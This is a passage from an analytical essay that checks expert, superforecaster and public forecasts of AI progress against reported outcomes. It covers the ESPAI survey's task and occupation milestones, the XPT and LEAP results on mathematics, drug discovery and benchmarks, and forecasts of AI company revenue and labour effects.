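The survey's best-known inconsistency is between the two columns of that table. AI Impacts calls the first milestone "high-level machine intelligence" and defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labor", comes when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

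| Round | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for machines doing every occupation was later than their date for every task by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

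Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but suggest some candidates. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse in research funding might therefore give a later date for occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but explaining most of it would take remarkable pessimism. On the original method, the probability that machines can do every task reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability that they can do every occupation reaches 20% only in 2051. If being able to do every task means being able to do every occupation, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a serious disruption to science before 2047.

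The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. People who have just thought about surgeons, and then about jobs even harder to automate, are likely to give a late date. An easy test would be to give some respondents the same list of jobs before the question about tasks.

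Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently than AI Impacts intended. The word "occupation" may make people think of physical work more than "task" does, and people can easily start considering whether employers will let machines do a job instead of whether machines could do it.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving each wording equal weight. The combined forecast is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. For tasks alone, the original method gave 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. For occupations alone, the 80% year was 2843.

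Part of the change comes from using the median probability for each year instead of the average. This matters because respondents are so divided about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near one, so few answers are close to the average. The median is not clearly better, since in a divided group it can jump when a few people change their minds. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in combining the two questions.

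The practical case for combining the task and occupation forecasts is that readers will remember only one number anyway. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Articles have therefore repeated 2047 much more often than 2116, though nothing in the survey suggests it is the better forecast. Even so, the combined date of 2073 is an odd replacement, because combining two answers that cannot both be right doesn't make the result right. The spread of answers in the reanalysis is probably more informative. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

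### What became of the tasks

Forecasts for the 39 tasks are much easier to check than forecasts for "every task", and some could be checked by December 2026. The table compares eight of these forecasts with what happened. Each forecast is the year when the combined curve gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible, and comes from the 2023 round unless otherwise noted.

| Task | Forecast | Reached | How sure |
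|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | about 2025 (about 2027 in the 2022 round) | 2023 or 2024 | Nearly certain |
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | By 2026 | Likely; inferred from METR's results on long software tasks |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model without help | 2028 or earlier | By 2026 | Likely, for the same reason |
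| Write a song that listeners can't tell from a real artist's new one | 2028 or earlier | Unclear | Depends on who listens and how closely |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2033 or earlier | By 2026, perhaps 2025 | Nearly certain for 2026; inferred from harder problems |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | By 2026 | Very sure |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 (about 2054 in the 2024 round) | 2026 | Very sure for open problems in general; the Millennium Prize solution awaits formal validation |
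| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Apparently not yet | Fairly sure |

The forecast for the open problem is the most striking miss. In October 2023, respondents put the solution 27 years away, in about 2050. In the December 2024 round, they put it at about 2054, according to Todd, even though AI Impacts subtitled that round's results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem less than two years later, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

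A forecast of even odds within 30 years still leaves some chance of an early success. If the chance were the same every year, someone with that view would give about a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months, so a single miss of this kind is a one-in-25 surprise. One such miss in a survey of 39 tasks would not be a reasonable basis for condemning it. The publishable theorems add to the evidence against the survey, since respondents put them 22 years away and they arrived in about three. But the mathematical tasks are not independent tests, because one advance in mathematical reasoning could bring success on all of them at once, and that seems to be roughly what happened.

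The evidence for the Putnam is indirect. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* notes that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school students, so that result doesn't settle the question for the Putnam, a university competition. But by the fall of 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and it is hard to believe that the Putnam was still too difficult for it.

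The researchers were about right on the order of the software and mathematics tasks. They expected simple programs first, then a whole website, a student competition, publishable theorems and finally a famous open problem. But they greatly overestimated the time between them. In the 2023 survey, they expected the first and last tasks to be about 25 years apart, while the whole sequence took about three years.

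ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, which complicates the scoring in two ways. A task that a lab completes in September 2026 may have been feasible up to a year earlier, so the true forecasting errors may be slightly larger than those in the table. A task that nobody has attempted may already be feasible, so even the answer for house wiring is not certain.

These eight tasks also don't represent the 39 well. Six are in software or mathematics, where progress was fast and easy to see, and the one task that needs a robot has not yet been achieved. The older survey rounds help correct for this. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, reported that researchers in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031, at writing bestsellers by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. By 2022 and 2023, the dates for truck drivers, salespeople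 and surgeons had moved later, as had the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016.

Some of that drift may be an artifact of the surveys. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even when AI had arguably done them, and a respondent who answers "a few years" in every round pushes the date back each time. Still, the drift shows that researchers don't always underestimate the pace of progress. Their forecast for an AI-written bestselling novel moved in the other direction, from 33 years away in 2016 to less than ten in 2023. That milestone will be awkward to judge because a book can sell well on the novelty of machine authorship, much as Racter found a publisher.

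### Should anyone ask researchers?

Critics of ESPAI usually object that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. AI Impacts largely agrees. Grace and colleagues write that the respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and 80,000 Hours reports that Grace regards such guesses as only weak evidence. AI Impacts adds that the answers vary so widely that most of them must be very inaccurate, whether or not the average is accurate.

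The survey contains further signs that many respondents had not thought their forecasts through. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years away. Yet when AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about that date, 44% said "not much". Most respondents (60%) also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working on it, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. AI Impacts then asked how far their area had come toward human-level performance since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. The survey's direct forecast for every task was 24 years, so people who had seen progress speed up were, on the whole, forecasting as if it would slow down. The two questions aren't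 quite the same, however, since every task includes the hardest areas.

The best defense of ESPAI is that it has asked the same questions of the same sort of people since 2016, longer than any other survey of researchers. A steady bias distorts a comparison over time less than it distorts a forecast of a single date. For instance, the gap between the two styles of question cancels out in a comparison of 2022 with 2023. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers' opinions changed than of when the events it asks about will happen.

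The reason for the change in opinion is less clear. The forecast date for AI to do every task moved earlier by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether such shifts reflect real evidence or an old habit of predicting human-level AI in some 15 to 25 years. The 2023 date, 24 years away, fits that habit, but the earlier dates were 45 and 38 years away, so the respondents clearly weren't repeating a fixed number. A change of opinion can also be mistaken even when a survey measures it well, as the open problem in mathematics showed.

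AI Impacts also argues that governments cannot avoid forecasting, because a decision to regulate a technology or speed it up already depends on a forecast. It adds that the rough guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a fair reason to survey researchers, but it doesn't show that they are the best people to ask. Trained forecasters are the obvious alternative, though in Todd's scoring of the 18 months to October 2026, they underestimated AI by more than the experts did. The XPT and LEAP allow a closer comparison because both groups answered the same questions.

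## Expert, superforecaster and public forecasts of scientific discovery

The XPT, the tournament on threats to humanity, ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT launched. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, debated and agreed on a team forecast. Each team also wrote the best case for its median and for plausible higher and lower figures. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. It also put some of the questions to a separate group of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

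Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months the debates had done little to change either side's views on the threats to humanity, although both sides had an incentive to share their best arguments.

### Four underestimates of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

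| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These seem to be the chances of a result at least this good or this early. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because results should land above its median as often as below. By that standard the experts' forecasts were too low and the superforecasters' were much too low. On QuALITY the experts' median was nearly right.

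The experts' lead on the Olympiad is smaller than it looks. If the question had been whether AI would reach gold standard by July 2025, a forecast of 2.3% would have a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% would have 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). The four results are also related, since better language models helped with all of them.

However, an earlier experiment found the same pattern. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers and superforecasters both made forecasts that were too low at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

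Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the tournament's climate questions. Green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of the technology they know best. Two fields are too few to establish that, but they are reason to be cautious about attributing the experts' better AI forecasts entirely to their knowledge of AI.

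Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no real difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. Taking the median of many forecasts mattered more than who made them. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual.

The college graduates did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. Some of their answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecasts put human extinction in the year 2500 and the number of people still to be born at 9 billion, but at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take only about 70 years. These graduates may have spent little time on each question, so their poor results don't mean that the public always forecasts badly.

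### Whom LEAP asks

LEAP looks for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues listed highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey when the first results came out, half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the makeup of the original lists, the main results did not change.

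LEAP also ties part of its panelists' pay to accuracy, whereas AI Impacts pays the same for any answer. LEAP's incentive is presumably weaker for questions about 2040, because nobody can score them for many years.

The main source on scientific discovery is LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The experts were 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so most of them do not build or study AI systems for a living. That seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these professions, few of them statistically significant.

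### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

Murphy and colleagues found that the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, compared with the experts' 75%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, as Epoch AI reports, which left the public's forecast with nine points of progress in five years. By September 2026, according to Todd, models had reached 94%. (Epoch AI has since revised the benchmark, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

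The experts' forecasts were closer than the public's, but the most accurate ones came from a minority of experts. Murphy and colleagues call the benchmark saturated at 90%, and 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030. Even these experts probably expected saturation to take longer than it did.

Rushing or misunderstanding the question is probably not the main reason members of the public gave lower figures. The typical member of the public spent 29 minutes on a LEAP survey, about two-thirds as long as the typical expert. But when Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

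LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. On its "Hard" problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the 2030 forecast of 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless.

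A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the "Hard" set had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked its question, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total number of different problems solved. The experts' forecasts were equivalent to about two of the 15 problems solved in 2026 and five in 2030. With so few problems, a couple of lucky answers could make a large difference.

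Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. A model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would get five or more out of 15 right only about 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of several competing models gets that lucky is higher, so the jump from 7% to 33% is weaker evidence of a wrong forecast than it seems.

A quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Their forecasts now look more accurate than the median expert's, although superforecasters as a group usually expect slightly less AI progress than experts do. On both benchmarks, the more accurate forecasters were a minority who expected high scores, and they could come from either group.

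Some forecasts of benchmarks do turn out well. The survey that Epoch AI checked had asked at around the end of 2024 for scores at the end of 2025, and its median for FrontierMath was 40%, less than a point from the result. On four other benchmarks the medians were:

- almost exact for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems (1.1 forecast, 1.13 reached)
- too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software (88% forecast, 80.9% reached)
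- too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks (62% forecast, 82% reached)
- too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% reached).

A wrong growth rate causes a smaller error in a one-year forecast than in a five-year one. But the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026, which was also only a year ahead, failed even sooner than the five-year forecast for FrontierMath.

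LEAP's panelists have moved their forecasts toward these results. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about AI's effect on society by 2040, and both experts and superforecasters gave higher forecasts than before.

### One median, many opinions

The next table gives the main answers from LEAP's survey on science. "Middle half" is the interquartile range of the experts' medians.

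| Question | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | similar | similar |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | similar | similar |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | similar | similar |
| Physics papers that engage with AI, 2030 | 25% | 15–50% | similar | 20% |
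| Materials science papers, 2030 | 30% | 15–60% | similar | 20% |
| Medical papers, 2030 | 30% | 20–50% | similar | 24% |
| Share of recently approved drugs' US sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 5% | 2–10% | similar | similar |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 10–50% | 45% | 15% |

Forecasts of AI's success on the Millennium Prize Problems are almost the same across groups but vary widely between individuals. A tenth of the experts gave AI a 95% or higher chance of success by 2040, and another tenth gave it 10% or less.

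The median expert's forecast of a 20% chance by 2030 implies about 4% a year over a little more than five years, the same as the historical base rate. In effect, the median expert expected AI to contribute to any solution found by then but not to make solutions more frequent. Between 2030 and 2040, the implied chance rises to about 7% a year.

AI solved one of the problems in the fall of 2026, about a year after the survey. If LEAP's 2030 question resolves as "yes", the median expert, who said 20%, will have a Brier score of 0.64. An expert at the upper quartile, who said 50%, will score 0.25, and one at the lower quartile, who said 10%, will score 0.81. One miss is weak evidence, but people also underestimated AI's progress on the benchmarks.

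### Reasons for high and low forecasts in mathematics

LEAP's panelists explained their forecasts in writing, and LEAP compared the explanations of those with high and low forecasts. The comparison shows where the two groups disagreed, but not how much each reason affected anyone's forecast.

Forecasters disagreed most clearly about what benchmarks prove. Many people with high forecasts cited the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and the rising scores on FrontierMath. One mathematician replied that gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved. Several people added that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The mathematician's distinction is correct, but AI went from Olympiad gold to a Millennium Prize Problem in a little over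 a year, so the people who extrapolated from the tests were right about the timing in mathematics.

Others with low forecasts thought that no amount of progress on tests would be enough, because these problems need new concepts. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Some thought that language models could never do more and that success would need "entirely new architectures", perhaps systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. The 2026 solution counts against this view, because either the problem needed no deep new concept or AI supplied one. It also counts against the need for new architectures, since a year is not much time to invent a new kind of system, train it and solve a famous problem with it.

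One panelist doubted that reinforcement learning could take a model past the best human mathematicians, because it needs problems whose answers someone can mark. People with high forecasts replied that mathematics has clear rules and verifiable answers. They emphasized tools such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. Lean can check a correct proof of a theorem that no person has proved, which removes much of the difficulty.

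The two sides also used base rates differently. Many people with low forecasts started from the record of one solution in 25 years, while people with high forecasts mostly ignored it or said that AI had changed the situation. But the record consisted entirely of human attempts, so it was informative about how hard the problems are for people and much less informative about AI, a new kind of solver that was improving every few months. A forecaster could have started from the 4% base rate and raised it for each year in which AI got better at mathematics. The median expert seems to have done something like this only for the 2030s.

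The panelists also gave different weight to public statements about the problems. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, within a year or a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Panelists with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

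The year and a half Hassabis gave ended in July 2026, so people who took his remark as a sign that a solution was near were much closer to right than people who relied on the Clay president. This one case doesn't show that company statements are generally reliable. Hassabis had an interest in sounding confident, but he also knew about unpublished work that the panel could not see, and the panelists who dismissed his statement seem to have considered only his motive.

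One surviving argument for low forecasts is that the Clay rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only prize so far took more than seven. A solution published in the fall of 2026 could not win the prize before the fall of 2028. Many people therefore thought "yes" almost impossible for 2027 or even 2030, whatever AI achieved, because they were forecasting the decision to award the prize rather than the solution itself. People also interpreted "substantial assistance" differently. Some counted any useful contribution by AI, while others noticed that the criteria require a contribution that was probably impossible without AI. Part of the spread in the forecasts must come from people answering slightly different questions.

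In the same survey, LEAP asked what share of its experts would agree in 2030 that AI still had various serious limitations. The median forecast was 30% for shallow reasoning and 50% for a limited ability to generalize. Some panelists who expected reasoning to remain a problem still thought that AI would surpass people in closed, formal domains such as mathematics and code. They were concerned about informal reasoning about a messy world, so the proofs of 2026 provide little evidence for or against their view.

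### Papers that mention AI

LEAP's question about scientific papers measures the spread of AI through science rather than any particular discovery. An earlier study classified papers as "AI-engaged", and LEAP asked what share would qualify if someone repeated the study in 2030. The share was about 3% in 2022, and the experts forecast roughly 30% for 2030, a tenfold rise in eight years, or 33% growth a year.

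Over the previous 37 years the share had risen elevenfold in physics, eightfold in materials science and fourteenfold in medicine, or 6% to 7% a year. The experts seem to be forecasting growth about five times as fast. But several panelists noted that much of the earlier rise came between 2015 and 2022, so the experts' forecast departs less from the recent trend than from the 37-year average. The public's forecast of about 21% is still a sevenfold rise.

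Many of the low forecasts come from doubt about the measurement. Repeating the study means looking for mentions of AI in paper abstracts, and researchers may stop mentioning AI there once everyone uses it, just as they don't mention using a computer. Other panelists replied that large publishers increasingly require authors to disclose their use of AI, but these disclosures can appear in the body of a paper, which a study of abstracts would not cover. If the doubters are right, the measured share could level off while actual use keeps rising, and a low forecast could be correct for a reason unrelated to slow progress.

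The panelists also expected differences between fields. Some areas of physics, such as particle physics and astrophysics, have huge amounts of data to search, but one panelist thought theorists would mention AI in an abstract only if it was central to the method. Materials science involves searching through combinations of a fixed set of elements, which suits AI well, and companies will pay for the results. In medicine, AI already reads scans and supports diagnoses, but much of the literature consists of observational studies and case reports, where panelists with low forecasts saw less use for AI.

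### Drugs and the pace of trials

AI can propose a new drug as quickly as a proof, but a company can't check the drug by reading it and must usually test it in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. The company then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

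One LEAP expert put the median time from a drug's discovery to market at over ten years. This delay matters even more because the question, as Murphy and colleagues explain it, counts drugs discovered using AI methods available after 2022. A drug discovered this way in 2023 would reach the market in about 2033 if testing took the usual ten years. The median expert nevertheless expected these drugs to account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030.

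Those forecasts could come true if some drugs move unusually fast, and several panelists noted that emergency authorizations can shorten the process. A misreading of the question could also have raised the numbers, since one expert with a high forecast assumed that older machine learning methods would count too. Another panelist asked whether simple statistical tools that chemists have long used would qualify as AI.

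The evidence from trials was mixed when the panel answered in the late summer of 2025. AI-discovered drugs had succeeded unusually often in Phase I, and many people with high forecasts relied on this. A skeptic replied that the early ones had moved quickly through Phase I but then had ordinary results in Phase II. This is roughly what we would expect if AI had become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but no better at choosing which biological process to target. According to one expert in the LEAP survey, no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase III when they responded, though one may have since.

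The panelists with high forecasts thought the later stages could speed up, because AI simulations of a drug's effects in the body might streamline trials and politicians of both US parties seemed to favor faster approval. Others thought the disruption at the FDA under the Trump administration could cause delays. Neither argument depends much on how capable the models become, so the breakthroughs in mathematics should change a drug forecast for 2030 very little. They could reasonably change a forecast for 2040, though, because drugs discovered in the late 2020s will have had time to finish their trials by then.

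The groups disagree most about 2040. The median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of recently approved drugs' sales, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. This is one of the few questions on which superforecasters expected clearly more from AI than experts did. LEAP doesn't identify the cause, but a common argument for high forecasts may explain it. If AI becomes a standard tool in every drug laboratory, most new drugs will be AI-discovered by definition, so forecasters can give a high number without expecting better drugs or faster development. People with low forecasts replied that much of the pharmaceutical industry is slow to take up new methods and would need at least a decade to change.

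The typical superforecaster gave a 25% chance that AI's share of sales would be 21% or less and a 25% chance that it would exceed 80%. This range is wide partly because the share is based on sales rather than the number of drugs, and a few drugs earn most of the money. Suppose that one of ten recently approved drugs has sales of $5 billion a year, the other nine have sales of $200 million each, and AI discovered only one of the ten. AI's share of sales would be 74% if it discovered the best seller and 3% if it discovered any of the others.

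## Forecasts of economic value

Sales of AI-discovered drugs are a small part of what people mean by AI's economic value, which can also include AI companies' revenue, the use of AI at work, productivity, and a country's total output and employment. These measures can grow at very different rates. In 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold and the share of work done with AI grew by perhaps half, while national output and employment showed no large effect.

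### From revenue to national output

Revenue is what customers pay the AI companies. Forecasters usually quote annualized revenue, or the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Revenue can jump within months if a fairly small number of customers decide to spend much more. For example, a software company that moves its programmers from a chatbot to coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, may pay many times as much even if no more of its employees use AI.

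The usual measure of AI use at work is the share of all work hours in which people get help from generative AI. This share rises only when more people use AI or use it for more of the day, and free tools can raise it without bringing in revenue.

Productivity is output per hour of work. If AI assists with 5.7% of work hours and people get 20% more done in those hours, output per hour across the economy rises by 1.1%. Spread over three years, that gain adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, which recently averaged 1.9% and varies for many other reasons. Economists also track total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by extra labor and equipment.

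Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. AI revenue doesn't simply add to it. If a law firm pays an AI company for research it used to buy from a freelancer, AI revenue goes up but GDP may not change. The effect on employment depends on whether the firm uses the time it saves to cut staff or take on more cases. Aging, trade policy and many other factors also affect GDP and employment, so AI's effect is hardest to see in these two measures.

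### Revenue

In the survey of one-year forecasts that Epoch AI checked, the 421 respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated baseline explains part of the miss. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, which would have closed roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but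 it grew about 4.8-fold.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. Anthropic grew from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI tripled in a year to over $40 billion. But the total mixes two accounting rules. When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its share of the price, while Anthropic counts all of it.

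The superforecasters' $90 billion was slightly more than the companies' own plans implied. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected 4 times or less. Their run rates were roughly $21 billion and $9 billion at the end of 2025, so that growth would bring their combined run rate to at most about $82 billion. The technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had earlier projected $85 billion by 2027, a projection it called optimistic.

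By You and Bye's figures, the combined growth rate rose from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and to an annual pace of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. There was good reason to expect a slowdown, because technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. One explanation they offer is that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to set off a new wave of adoption, much as ChatGPT had done three years earlier. On that view, revenue follows a series of S-curves, and forecasters have to guess how many more are coming.

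The clearest candidate for a forecast that was too high is Todd's own median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026. The year isn't over, and Todd says only that this may turn out to be overoptimistic. If the $105 billion of mid-August kept growing at the 7.5-fold pace, it would reach about $224 billion by the end of December. At the 2025 pace it would reach about $188 billion. So the forecast is right only if growth has hardly slowed, and You and Bye saw some signs that it was slowing. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. (Todd may also be counting more than these two companies, which would make $225 billion somewhat easier to reach.)

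Epoch AI's respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to raise concern.

Growth like this can't continue for long without showing up in national statistics. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match the present world economy in log(1,000) ÷ log(3) = 6.3 years. You and Bye present a similar calculation as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It is still a useful check on other forecasts, because anyone who expects ordinary GDP growth through the early 2030s must also expect AI revenue growth to slow sharply before then.

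### Use at work and jobs

Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025. That was too low, since Todd gives the measured figure as 5.7%, but they may still have overestimated growth. LEAP had shown them a baseline of 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double in about a year. A later estimate of the baseline was 4.1%, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other groups, used 3.35%. Starting from either of those figures, use grew by 40% to 70%. The comparison is uncertain because the measurements come from different versions of the research, but it suggests that the forecasts were too low mainly because the 2% baseline was too low.

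Either way, work use grew far more slowly than revenue, which rose 4.7-fold over the same year. Spending per assisted hour must have risen a lot, unless much of the new revenue came from outside the US workplace. Todd forecasts that the share will reach 12% by 2027, which would require it to double again, and thinks this could still be on track.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Some groups of workers may still have been affected. Karger and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them.

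In late 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have a year of experience or less. That share was about 7%, down from 15% in 2019 and again in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 7.8% in 2040 and the median superforecaster expected 10%. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI, and others to the wider economy.

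The forecasters deserve only a little credit for predicting a normal 2026, because people who think AI will never matter much and many who expect explosive growth in the 2030s would have predicted the same. Separating these views requires survey questions about later years and about how respondents' forecasts depend on AI's progress.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished, and kept the 121 who met their criteria: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. Only two of these economists came from the especially well-known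 group, which included Nobel Prize winners.

Because the response rate was so low, the sample may not represent economists in general, but those who took part spent an average of eight hours on the survey, compared with under an hour for a typical LEAP survey. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and gave prizes for the best explanations.

The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

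- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

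The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030.

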